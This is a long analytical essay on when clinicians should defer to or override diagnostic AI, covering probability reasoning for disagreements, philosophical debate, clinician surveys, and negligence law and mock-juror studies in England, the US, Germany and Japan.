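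The second premise is usually a claim about averages, which may not hold for a particular clinician or patient. In the chest X-ray experiment, about one radiologist in five did at least as well as the AI. Queen of Hearts detects most heart attacks but misses many in patients with left bundle branch block. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow. A model could do well on typical plasma cells and still fail on the variants most common in aggressive disease, where a correct answer matters most.

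A clinician can't dismiss the output of a system that is more accurate on average just because it may be wrong about a particular patient. That reasoning would justify ignoring any medical test. She needs a specific reason, such as a known weakness of the software or audit results showing that she outperforms it.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the clinician's own judgment adds nothing once she knows the system's. In the chest X-ray experiment, a formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone, so the radiologists' judgment did add something. But the radiologists combined the two estimates badly when they did it themselves. A defender of deference can therefore reply that most doctors would do better to follow the AI than to try to improve on it.

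### Replacing the clinician's reasons or adding to them

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines this reply. Lange thinks some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning sources that are much better placed than the user to find the truth about a subject and can help the user do so. He then sets out what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

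The main argument for preemptionism is based on the system's track record. Suppose the software is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the doctor is right in 800, and they disagree in 200. The software must then be right in 150 of the 200 disagreements and the doctor in 50. If she always follows the software, she gets 150 of these cases right. If she overrides it in 40 of them, she does better only if she is right in more than 20 of those 40, even though she is right in only a quarter of the disagreements overall.

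Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons. The system may lack information that its users have, and its good record may lead them to assume it has already taken everything into account. It also shows no hesitation or faulty reasoning that would warn them of an error. Finally, a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output is left with no reasons.

The first of these objections is the most serious in a clinic, because software that reads only the mammogram cannot take into account that the woman has felt a lump. Regular audits can partly address the second. The third matters less to a patient, who would probably rather have a correct diagnosis without reasons than a wrong one with good reasons.

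Lange proposes instead that the AI output should count as one strong reason among others. In practice, users would defer by default but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which researchers have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A human or another AI system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system plausibly did not consider.

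These conditions fit many of the cases above. Left bundle branch block falls under the second and the lump under the fourth. But an overconfident doctor can nearly always think of something the software might not have accounted for, and the cardiologists who rejected correct output in the aortic stenosis experiment may have done that. A doctor can use the conditions to decide when to stop deferring, but not to decide how much weight the output should then have.

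### A disagreement in numbers

Probability theory can supply the weight. A likelihood ratio states how many times more common a result is among people with a disease than among people without it. For a positive result it is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and for a negative result it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. If two readers make their errors independently, then

odds of disease after both readings = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

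Suppose that 0.6% of women at a screening service have breast cancer. An AI system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, so its positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16. A radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and the same specificity, so her negative result has a ratio of 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. The AI is therefore the better reader. If it flags a woman whom the radiologist clears, then

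(0.006 / 0.994) × 16 × 0.26 ≈ 0.025

These odds correspond to a probability of about 2.5%. The estimate would be 8.8% from the AI result alone and 0.16% from the radiologist's alone, so ignoring either result makes the estimate badly wrong.

Whether to recall a woman depends on how high the chance of cancer must be to justify a recall. The chance is about 2.5% when the AI flags a woman whom the radiologist clears, and about 1.9% when the radiologist flags a woman whom the AI clears. A service that considers recall worthwhile above 1% should recall both women, and one that sets the threshold at 5% should recall neither. Following the AI is right in both cases only if the threshold lies between 1.9% and 2.5%. Following the radiologist is never right in both cases, because it means recalling the woman at lower risk but not the one at higher risk.

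The AI's and the radiologist's errors are unlikely to be independent, because both read the same image. Among 100,000 women, 600 have cancer. The AI misses 120 of them and the radiologist misses 150. Each also flags 4,970 healthy women. The table shows which women the AI would flag and the radiologist would clear.

| Overlap between the readers' errors | With cancer | Without cancer | Chance of cancer |
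|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 120 | 4,722 | 2.5% |
| Both miss 100 of the same cancers | 50 | 4,722 | 1.0% |
| Both flag 3,000 of the same healthy women | 120 | 1,970 | 5.7% |
| Both kinds of overlap | 50 | 1,970 | 2.5% |

If the AI and the radiologist tend to make the same errors, 2.5% could be too high or too low, depending on which errors they share. If they tend to miss the same faint cancers, the AI finds few that the radiologist has missed, so a flag from the AI alone is more likely to be a false alarm. If they tend to mistake the same harmless shadows for cancer, fewer of these flags are false alarms, so the chance of cancer is higher.

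Overlap also affects how often deference is right. With both kinds of overlap, the radiologist finds only 20 cancers that the AI missed, and the chance of cancer when she alone flags a woman falls to 1.0%. Following the AI is then correct for any limit between 1.0% and 2.5%. The case for deferring when the AI clears a mammogram is stronger when the radiologist finds fewer cancers that it missed.

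Information that only the clinician has can matter more than either reading. In the 2.5% case, the radiologist might find that the suspicious area has not changed for six years, while the AI has not analysed the earlier mammograms. If a lack of change is a fifth as common with cancer as without it, the chance of cancer falls to 0.5%, and she is right to overrule the AI. If the woman has instead felt a new lump there, and this is ten times as common with cancer as without it, the chance rises to 20%, and the radiologist should abandon her own negative reading. In both cases, she must not count information a second time if it has already influenced her reading.

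No radiologist can do this calculation for every mammogram, and simple shortcuts can mislead. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities and rescales the result, which amounts to averaging them. In the example, averaging 8.8% and 0.16% gives 4.5%, nearly twice the correct figure. The error is much larger when both readers flag the same woman. Each flag alone implies an 8% to 9% chance of cancer, so the average does too, but two independent flags together imply a 59% chance.

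A service can instead measure how often women turn out to have cancer after each kind of disagreement. In Grampian, clinicians have so far found cancer in 0.8% of the women whom only Mia flagged, while 9% of PRAIM's safety-net alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The software, its threshold and the readers all differed between the two, so neither figure would be a safe guide for another service.

### Second opinions

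Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", which Pozzi and colleagues discuss in detail. It requires a doctor whose diagnosis conflicts with the AI's to get a second opinion from another physician. Two doctors can explain their reasoning to each other, correct each other's mistakes and share responsibility for the decision, none of which an AI system can do, so Kempt and Nagel do not let it overrule the doctor.

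Arbitration in breast screening already works much the same way. The rule suits screening because a day's delay does little harm. It suits an emergency department less well, since a patient with a blocked artery may lose heart muscle while the doctor looks for a colleague. The rule also takes time from other work. In the example with independent errors, the AI and the radiologist disagree about nearly 10% of women, and only about 2% of these women have cancer.

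The second doctor may also make the same mistake as the first. If both learned to look for ST elevation, both may miss a blocked artery that doesn't cause it, even when the software detects the blockage. A second opinion is most useful when the second doctor has different information or skills, or doesn't know the first doctor's opinion.

Pozzi and colleagues also object that the rule treats agreement as safe. They cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who call it "false confirmation" when the doctor and the AI agree but are both wrong. In the example, both readers clear 30 of the 600 women with cancer if their errors are independent, and 100 if they tend to miss the same cancers. Under the rule of disagreement, these women never get a second opinion. Agreement on a positive result can also mislead, because with both kinds of overlap in the table, a woman flagged by both readers has a 12.5% chance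 of cancer instead of 59%.

Giving the doctor the final say doesn't solve the problem either. Pozzi and colleagues observe that many guidelines require a human to be able to overrule an AI system but don't make clear when someone should. They cite the 2015 Smiler rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled a computerised safety system. The crash illustrates that an override can cause harm too, though a single theme park accident is weak evidence about medicine.

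Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can settle every disagreement, because the right response depends on why the doctor and the system disagree. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The doctor may have noticed something the system could not, or the two may weigh the risks of clotting and bleeding differently. The doctor could take the system's advice into account without fully following it, by choosing a short course of treatment.

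This is sensible for many treatment decisions, but a compromise isn't necessarily safer than either original plan. A short course could expose the patient to bleeding without preventing a dangerous clot. The approach also helps less with yes-or-no readings. Pozzi and colleagues say that AI outputs can stand alone as evidence only in exceptional cases, such as imaging for diabetic eye disease. Reading a screening mammogram is close to such a case, because the radiologist usually knows little about the woman beyond her images. A service that reads thousands of mammograms needs a rule for ordinary disagreements, even if radiologists may depart from it.

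### Correlation, causes and explanations

Some philosophers deny that AI systems can be authorities in medicine. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) argue that a doctor's authority comes from medicine's use of the scientific method to look for causes, whereas medical AI, however accurate, finds statistical correlations. They conclude that AI should remain a tool under the authority of medical practice as long as finding causes is also a goal of medicine.

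This is a good reason not to let a correlation decide a treatment. A system might learn that patients who receive a certain drug die more often, only because doctors give that drug to the sickest patients. It is a weaker reason to reject a system's reading. A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer, and a system that predicts the result well is useful even if nobody knows how it does so. Correlations can stop holding when machines or patients change, as happened at the two London services where the software flagged far too many women, but local testing can detect this.

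Another objection is that opaque systems compromise care even when they are accurate. Doctors often cannot tell which features of an image produced a score, so they cannot explain the result to the patient. Explanations help patients accept bad news, choose between treatments and continue one despite unpleasant side effects. Explanations also show respect, and the American Medical Association's code of ethics gives patients a right to have their questions answered. On this view, doctors should rely on opaque systems only when they can confirm the result independently, or when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose.

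The philosopher Alex John London replies that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still cannot explain why lithium stabilises mood. Defenders of the objection answer that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient led to the choice and what the trials found. With an opaque system, the doctor may not know which facts mattered.

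For a screening test, however, the doctor can often explain enough. She can tell a woman that the software flagged an area of her mammogram, how many women with such a flag have cancer, and that a further examination will show whether she is one of them. That examination also independently checks the software's finding, as an echocardiogram does after an alert from EchoNext.

The objection is therefore weakest when the output leads to a further test and stronger when it leads straight to treatment. It also has some force when the software clears a patient, because no further test follows and the patient may never know there was anything to explain. Adding explanations to the software may not help much. The pooled experiments found no clear benefit, and Pozzi and colleagues warn that explanations can give doctors a false sense of justification.

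### The patient's values

An accurate diagnosis does not determine what a patient should do about it. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* warns of a return to paternalism in the form of "computer knows best". It reports that most algorithms that recommend treatment favour the option that maximises life expectancy, while a patient may prefer the one that causes least pain.

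A defender of deference can accept this and limit the argument to diagnosis. The doctor would adopt the system's answer on whether a valve is severely narrowed, then discuss with the patient whether to operate. This answers most of the objection, since preferences don't affect whether the valve is narrow.

But values also matter before the diagnosis, in choosing the threshold for further tests. A woman with a 2.5% chance of cancer might want a biopsy if her sister died of the disease, or prefer to wait if an earlier false alarm caused her months of anxiety. Screening services have to set one threshold for everyone, but after a recall the doctor can discuss the woman's own chance with her. That discussion requires a reliable probability, not just a label of "suspicious" or "clear".

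### How melanoma clinicians see the obligation

Partridge and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. The clinicians were 17 dermatologists, 6 general practitioners and 7 melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin. Twenty-five of the 30 had used imaging technology with AI tools, some only in research.

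Most of the clinicians did not feel obliged to defer to the AI. They often preferred to decide first and then check the AI result for reassurance. One melanographer said, "I quite like it when AI agrees with me." In the few cases where they were still unsure, some used it as a second opinion. They valued clinical judgment because AI analyses only an image, whereas they can feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and compare it with the patient's other moles.

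These are good reasons to weigh the AI output against other evidence, but not to consult it only for reassurance. A clinician who accepts the output only when it agrees with her becomes more confident without correcting any of her mistakes, and is especially exposed to false confirmation. Partridge and colleagues note that once an AI system is known to be more accurate than the clinician, the freedom to dismiss it becomes hard to defend ethically.

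One dermatologist said they would remove a lesion that still looked suspicious even if the AI classified it as benign. This can be justified because removing a harmless mole usually does much less harm than missing a melanoma. But the same reasoning applies when the AI flags a lesion that the dermatologist thinks is benign. A clinician who acts on her own suspicions but never on the AI's warnings is therefore favoring her own judgment rather than being cautious.

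Participants also worried that beginners would not recognise the software's mistakes, while the experts who could recognise them often felt they didn't need the software. Some participants concluded that only experts should use AI. That would withhold it from the people it could help most, so letting beginners use it under supervision may be better.

Medical students, like experienced clinicians, tend to prefer human judgment. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail when it conflicts with a well-tested and accurate algorithm about treatment, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. There are better reasons to trust a doctor's judgment about treatment than about reading a scan. The survey did not measure whether patients would do better if doctors acted on the students'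 views.

### Responsibility without control

If a doctor must follow the system unless she has an independent reason not to, she may have little choice. Pozzi and van den Hoven describe intensive care, where software can predict that a patient's circulation is about to fail. The doctor has no time to investigate how the software reached its prediction and often has no other way to check it. If she ignored the warning, she would be taking a moral risk that she could not justify at the time. She remains responsible for what happens even though she depends almost completely on the system.

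*Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports that most authors still hold the doctor responsible even if AI does many of the tasks. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that accountability cannot pass to a system that cannot make moral choices. This is correct, but it does not make the doctor solely accountable, because manufacturers and hospital managers can also make moral choices.

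Doctors already rely on results they cannot check. A doctor who treats a heart attack based on a troponin test does not repeat the laboratory's work, and few people would blame her for a faulty result unless it clearly did not fit the patient. She is responsible for ordering the right test, noticing when the result makes no sense and acting on it properly, while the laboratory is responsible for the measurement. The same division of responsibility would work for AI if someone were as clearly responsible for its accuracy as the laboratory is for the troponin test.

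Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, proposes treating the physician and the AI as a single responsible unit. Both do shape the diagnosis, but only the physician can apologise to the patient or lose a licence, so the blame would probably still fall on the physician. Aiersilan also wants hospitals to protect clinicians who override a flawed recommendation. That protection should also cover clinicians who reasonably follow a well-tested system that turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, they will have a reason to override the system even when they believe it is right.

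Pozzi and van den Hoven hold designers partly responsible for building systems that allow doctors to think and act responsibly. Doctors share this duty, individually and collectively, and must monitor whether their working conditions let them meet their obligations. The law may divide responsibility differently, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that statistical superiority alone creates no legal duty to adopt AI. Whatever the law requires, a hospital that expects its doctors to defer should tell them in advance which outputs to act on, when to ask a colleague and for which patients the software performs poorly. Without that guidance, doctors have to work this out alone while a patient waits, and they lack the means to exercise the responsibility they have been given.

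## Negligence law on using, following and overriding AI

A doctor who follows or overrides an AI system may have to defend that decision in court. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor's conduct fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. A wrong diagnosis alone isn't enough, because competent doctors also make mistakes. The court decides whether a reasonably competent doctor could have acted the same way, so the software's accuracy matters only if it changes what such a doctor would do.

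### The tests that courts apply

In England the main test comes from *Bolam* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that this opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a practice that many doctors follow. Under *Montgomery* (2015), doctors must tell patients about material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or this particular patient, would probably consider significant.

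American courts have traditionally judged doctors by professional custom, or what other doctors normally do. Each side brings expert witnesses, and a jury decides between them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, note that courts in some states now use a different standard, based on what a reasonable physician would do. Most claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

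Both systems give doctors some protection while practice is changing. Under *Bolam*, two practices can both be proper, so a screening service that uses AI and one that keeps two human readers can each meet the standard.

### Liability when the AI is right or wrong

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines eight situations under American law. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the paper concluded that a doctor faces liability only if the care departs from the accepted standard and the patient is injured as a result. The fifth column of the table applies that rule, and the last column applies it to a possible future in which following the AI has become standard care.

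| AI recommends | AI is | Doctor | Patient injured | Liability now | Liability if following AI is standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Follows | No | No | No |
| Standard care | Right | Overrides | Yes | Likely | Likely |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | No | No |
| Standard care | Wrong | Overrides | No | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Right | Follows | No | No | No |
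| Non-standard care | Right | Overrides | Yes | No | Likely |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Likely | No |
| Non-standard care | Wrong | Overrides | No | No | No |

At present, a doctor who gives standard care is safe from liability whatever the AI recommends. Price and colleagues therefore consider it legally safest to use AI only to confirm what the doctor already intended to do. They regret this, because the software helps most when it is right and the usual practice is wrong.

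Suppose the software correctly reports a blocked artery in a patient having a heart attack, but the emergency doctor finds no ST elevation under the usual millimetre criteria and does not activate the catheter laboratory. If those criteria are the local standard, following them protects the doctor from liability even though the patient loses heart muscle. In England the patient could argue under *Bolitho* that dismissing the alert was illogical, since the criteria miss more than half of blocked arteries.

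The table fits treatment better than the reading of scans, because a guideline can specify a standard dose but not whether a particular mammogram is normal. For scans, the standard is a competent reading, so a radiologist who clears a mammogram that the AI flagged breaches that standard only if a competent radiologist with the same images and the same flag would have acted differently.

### How the standard changes as AI becomes customary

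The table's last two columns differ in two rows, and those rows will probably not change at the same time. Price and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec, expect that doctors will be able to defend departing from standard care by citing an AI's advice well before courts hold them liable for rejecting such advice. If they are right, doctors will for a time be fairly safe from liability whether they follow the advice or reject it.

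According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, using medical AI is not yet customary, and failing to use it is not yet negligent. In *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) expect this to change in radiology. They write that if diagnosis with AI becomes general practice, a doctor who fails to use a high-performing system could breach the duty of care, and one who overrides it and harms a patient could face significant liability.

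Ueda and colleagues write mainly about Japan, where the health ministry stated in 2018 that AI is a tool and the physician bears final responsibility for the diagnosis. They discuss a physician who suspects an abnormality but withdraws the finding because the AI reports none, and say the physician should reach an independent conclusion instead of relying blindly on the software. They add that advanced AI may raise the standard of care by requiring doctors both to remain competent without it and to supervise it well. A radiologist could then be at fault for losing the skill to read scans without AI, even if her employer scheduled AI-assisted reading all day.

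### Berz's conditions for a legal duty

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the legal scholar Amelie Berz gives the fullest account of when English law might require a doctor to use or follow AI. She argues that higher average accuracy creates no duty by itself. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the one being sued, and it may still perform poorly for groups of patients who were rare in the training data. To win, Berz says, a patient would have to show that the system's superiority was decisive for that patient and that doctor, which will rarely be possible.

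She then sets out three conditions for a duty to use a system:

1. A regulator has approved it for this use, because the law cannot require a doctor to use a device unlawfully.
2. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the NHS, or a medical royal college has endorsed it. Approval shows mainly that a device is safe and technically sound, while endorsement means that experts have also examined whether it helps patients at a reasonable cost.
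3. Doctors know enough about its purpose, training data and weaknesses to judge when to use it.

Once these conditions hold, Berz expects doctors to use the system or explain why they did not. Good explanations include that the system was unavailable, that the patient differed from those it was designed for, and that the patient refused. General unease about AI is not enough. Doctors have a duty to follow a particular output only if they can also understand in clinical terms why the system produced it. Even then, overriding the output isn't automatically negligent, but the doctor must have a clinical reason.

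Following an endorsed system will usually count as reasonable, unless the doctor ignores its known limits. Queen of Hearts, for example, often misses heart attacks in patients with left bundle branch block. A doctor who sent such a patient home only because the software found no occlusion would have trouble defending that decision, since the weakness is published.

Courts judge a doctor's conduct by what was known at the time, which is often only probabilities, so an average can be relevant even though Berz is right that it doesn't prove what happened to one patient. Berz accepts that courts weigh the size of a risk alongside the severity of the harm and the cost of avoiding it. If a well-tested alert suggests serious heart disease and an ultrasound would confirm or rule it out, a court might find it illogical to ignore the alert, even before NICE has endorsed the system. Berz notes that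 English courts have used *Bolitho* to question doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology.

Proving that the AI would have helped may also be easier than she suggests. Google's system flagged only a quarter of interval cancers in the NHS study, so a woman with an interval cancer could not use that figure alone to show that AI would probably have found hers. But her mammogram is still on file, so an expert could run the software on it. If it flagged the right area, her case would be much stronger. She would still have to show that her radiologists would have acted on the flag, and radiologists in Grampian dismissed most of Mia's flags.

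### Whether a doctor must understand the output

Berz's requirement that doctors understand why the AI produced an output is the most doubtful part of her argument. Doctors prescribe drugs such as lithium although nobody fully knows how they work. Berz answers that drugs have passed trials with clear standards, while the standards for AI are less developed. That is a good reason to demand better trials of AI, but not a reason to demand explanations. Once a system has met her first two conditions, a doctor has much the same assurance about it as about a drug.

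Vidalis (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine*, takes the more convincing view that doctors need to know a device's likely benefits and risks, not the details of how it works. A doctor can tell a court that a validated test with a known error rate was positive, as doctors already do with blood tests. This is a reason even a doctor who cannot question an output can give, though Berz worries that such a doctor would have none.

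Explanations can also mislead. Many imaging systems produce a heat map of the areas that most influenced the score, but the map does not show why those areas mattered. A map centred on a scar can look as convincing as one centred on a tumour. Berz suggests that a doctor might be liable for failing to investigate when the map contradicts the prediction. This would be fair only if such maps reliably showed what the software had used. Berz acknowledges that explanations sometimes overwhelm doctors, and the pooled experiments described earlier showed no clear benefit from them.

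Applied strictly, the requirement would also mean that doctors had no duty to act on some useful alerts. EchoNext, for example, uses patterns in the ECG that cardiologists cannot see, so they could never fully check its reasoning. Doctors would not have to respond to its warning even by ordering a harmless ultrasound, however good the trial results were.

A narrower version is easier to defend. Berz proposes that the software display how uncertain its estimate is and whether the patient is unlike those in the training data. This information helps a doctor decide whether to trust the output for that patient, even if nobody can explain how the software reached it.

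### Mock jurors and treatment advice

Tobia and colleagues tested how potential jurors judge doctors who use AI. In March 2020, about 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a short case. A woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

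Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German physicians because German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
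| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

When the AI advised standard care, participants in all four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. When it recommended a non-standard dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor. This conflicts with the rule in Price and colleagues' analysis, under which a doctor who gives the standard dose is safe. In 2020, participants rated the doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice higher than the one who refused.

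In the American results, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points in the first experiment to 0.7 in the second, and the difference for non-standard advice was no longer statistically significant. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two non-standard decisions equivalent, but the margin they had set for equivalence was about 0.8 points in the American sample, which is larger than the 0.7-point penalty they treat as meaningful. Their confidence interval is more informative because it makes a difference above 0.4 points unlikely.

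All these comparisons also share a weakness, because the patient is harmed in every scenario. The AI's advice therefore turns out badly whenever the doctor accepts it and appears correct whenever the doctor rejects it. Participants may have punished doctors for overriding advice that proved right rather than for overriding AI as such, and the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

### Mock jurors and missed findings

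A second group of experiments concerns radiologists who miss something the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Participants read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions with or without AI, and told some of them how often the AI makes mistakes. The university gives these results for the brain bleed:

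| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and its negative results are sometimes wrong (with the rate) | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants had some reason to be harsher when the AI had found the bleed, because the radiologist had received a warning. But dismissing a warning is less careless when such warnings are often false. In Grampian, fewer than one in 100 of Mia's extra flags have so far led to a cancer diagnosis. A jury would hear about one woman whose flag was correct, but not about the many others whose flags the same radiologists had rightly dismissed. Bernstein says that telling jurors about AI's error rates makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who disagree with it, so lawyers will probably fight over whether jurors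 hear those rates.

Radiologists faced a similar problem before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an image, jurors find it hard to excuse the person who missed it. An AI mark points out the abnormality before the radiologist makes a decision. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep these marks permanently with the images, so the patient's lawyer could show the jury the exact spot the radiologist dismissed.

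How a radiologist uses the software also seems to affect blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, again about a missed brain bleed. Radiology Business reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI result already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

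### The incentives and the limits of the experiments

If real juries behave in this way, the legally safest course for a radiologist is to act on nearly every AI flag, because overriding a correct flag could lead to a lawsuit, while recalling a healthy woman rarely does. Doctors would then have a legal incentive to defer to the AI even where their own judgment adds something, and patients would face more unnecessary tests and worry.

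The incentive to read twice is also questionable. Reading first did not make radiologists more accurate in the chest X-ray experiment, so reading every scan twice could protect the doctor in court while taking time from other patients. It might still help radiologists keep their skills.

Unlike jurors in a real case, participants in these experiments did not hear competing experts or discuss the case with each other. They were told that harm had occurred, so their answers do not measure how often following or overriding AI harms patients. Tobia and colleagues excluded a third of their participants for failing questions about the text, although including them did not change the main result. In England, a judge would decide the case and give reasons, so the findings are only indirect evidence about English law. These ratings are too weak a basis for doctors to change how they treat patients,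 but hospitals and insurers could use them to decide which practices to study.

### Court cases and records

No court appears to have published a judgment on whether a clinician was negligent for using, following or overriding a diagnostic AI system. Price and colleagues found almost no relevant case law in 2019, and in September 2026 Tacconelli and colleagues still cited the shortage of real cases as a reason for using vignettes. According to an undated CAFE commentary, courts have not ruled on whether doctors must use AI that outperforms them.

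The first claims have been filed. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Daniel Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received claims that identify AI as a possible factor. He also reports that the General Medical Council has received complaints about doctors' misuse of AI. This evidence is second-hand, and the negligence claims could concern software that writes clinic notes rather than software that reads scans. Many claims settle without a judgment, so a clear ruling may take years.

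The lack of judgments doesn't mean doctors are safe from lawsuits. In Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over the use of ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction. The gap was eight years for CT and four for MRI, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

Until courts rule, good records will be a doctor's best protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI output, giving a reason beyond the fact that the AI produced it. For many of the flags that clinicians dismissed in Grampian, a short entry such as "calcified vessel" or "no change since last mammogram" would be enough.

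Missing records can count against a hospital. In *Keefe*, as Berz describes it, the court viewed an employee's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, a missing call log did not have this effect because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital could therefore find it harder to defend a doctor if it deletes AI outputs that it had a duty to keep. Many hospitals will have this duty under the EU AI Act.

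### Hospitals and manufacturers

A patient can often sue parties other than the doctor. Ueda and colleagues explain that in Japan a hospital can be liable for the negligence of a physician it employs, and that the doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer may each owe the patient compensation on different legal grounds. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a harmful AI outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

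For now, doctors bear more of the liability risk than developers. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts hold the professional responsible when AI only assists. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, describes courts as reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare software. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* describes a proposal by Abràmoff and colleagues to make the developer liable when a clinician has used the software properly, but not when the clinician used it only as an aid. Almost all the systems now reading mammograms and ECGs work as aids, so the proposal would leave doctors with most of the risk.

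Product liability law may shift some of the liability to the AI's manufacturer. It lets a patient recover compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Ueda and colleagues say that Japanese law generally does not treat software supplied online as a product, but a 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software. A wrong output would not automatically prove a defect, since even a good system makes errors. The patient would have a stronger case if, for example, an update had made the system miss far more cancers.

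Manufacturers often state in their terms of use that the physician makes the final decision. Ueda and colleagues doubt that this is enough to protect manufacturers, and think they must also explain the system's limits and what to do when it disagrees with the doctor. This duty helps clinicians, because a doctor who was not told about a known weakness has a better defence against a negligence claim. Hospitals should pass on such warnings and record that they did so.

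### What patients must be told

*Montgomery* requires doctors to disclose material risks, but using AI is not in itself a risk. Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgment. She also thinks a known weakness in a system can be a material risk. If the system performs worse in a particular group, doctors may need to tell patients in that group, but they might not need to disclose a mere lack of data about it. Vidalis also includes the use of AI in the information patients need for consent. Ueda and colleagues write that doctors in Japan have no clear legal duty to mention AI while it remains a supplementary tool.

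Joshua Hatherley disagrees that doctors have a general moral obligation to disclose their use of AI. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), he rejects four arguments for the obligation, based on risk, patients' rights, autonomy, and the importance of the information to the patient's decision (materiality). He discusses systems that support a clinician's decision and do not change after approval.

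The argument from risk is that AI may fail in new hospitals, be biased against some patients or be vulnerable to manipulated images. Hatherley replies that some of these dangers are exaggerated, and that hospitals should fix or stop using systems that are too unreliable. He argues that asking patients to accept the danger would shift responsibility to them from the hospital and the manufacturer. He also sees a double standard, because doctors do not warn patients about their own biases.

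Hatherley's reply is stronger against vague warnings that AI can be biased than in cases where a hospital has measured the problem. A hospital can know, for example, that its software ranks patients over 80 less accurately than younger ones, though it seldom has such figures for each doctor. It may still have good reason to use the software for older patients if the software improves on ordinary care. But those patients could reasonably want to know that a clear result is less reliable for them, and here Berz's position is more convincing than Hatherley's.

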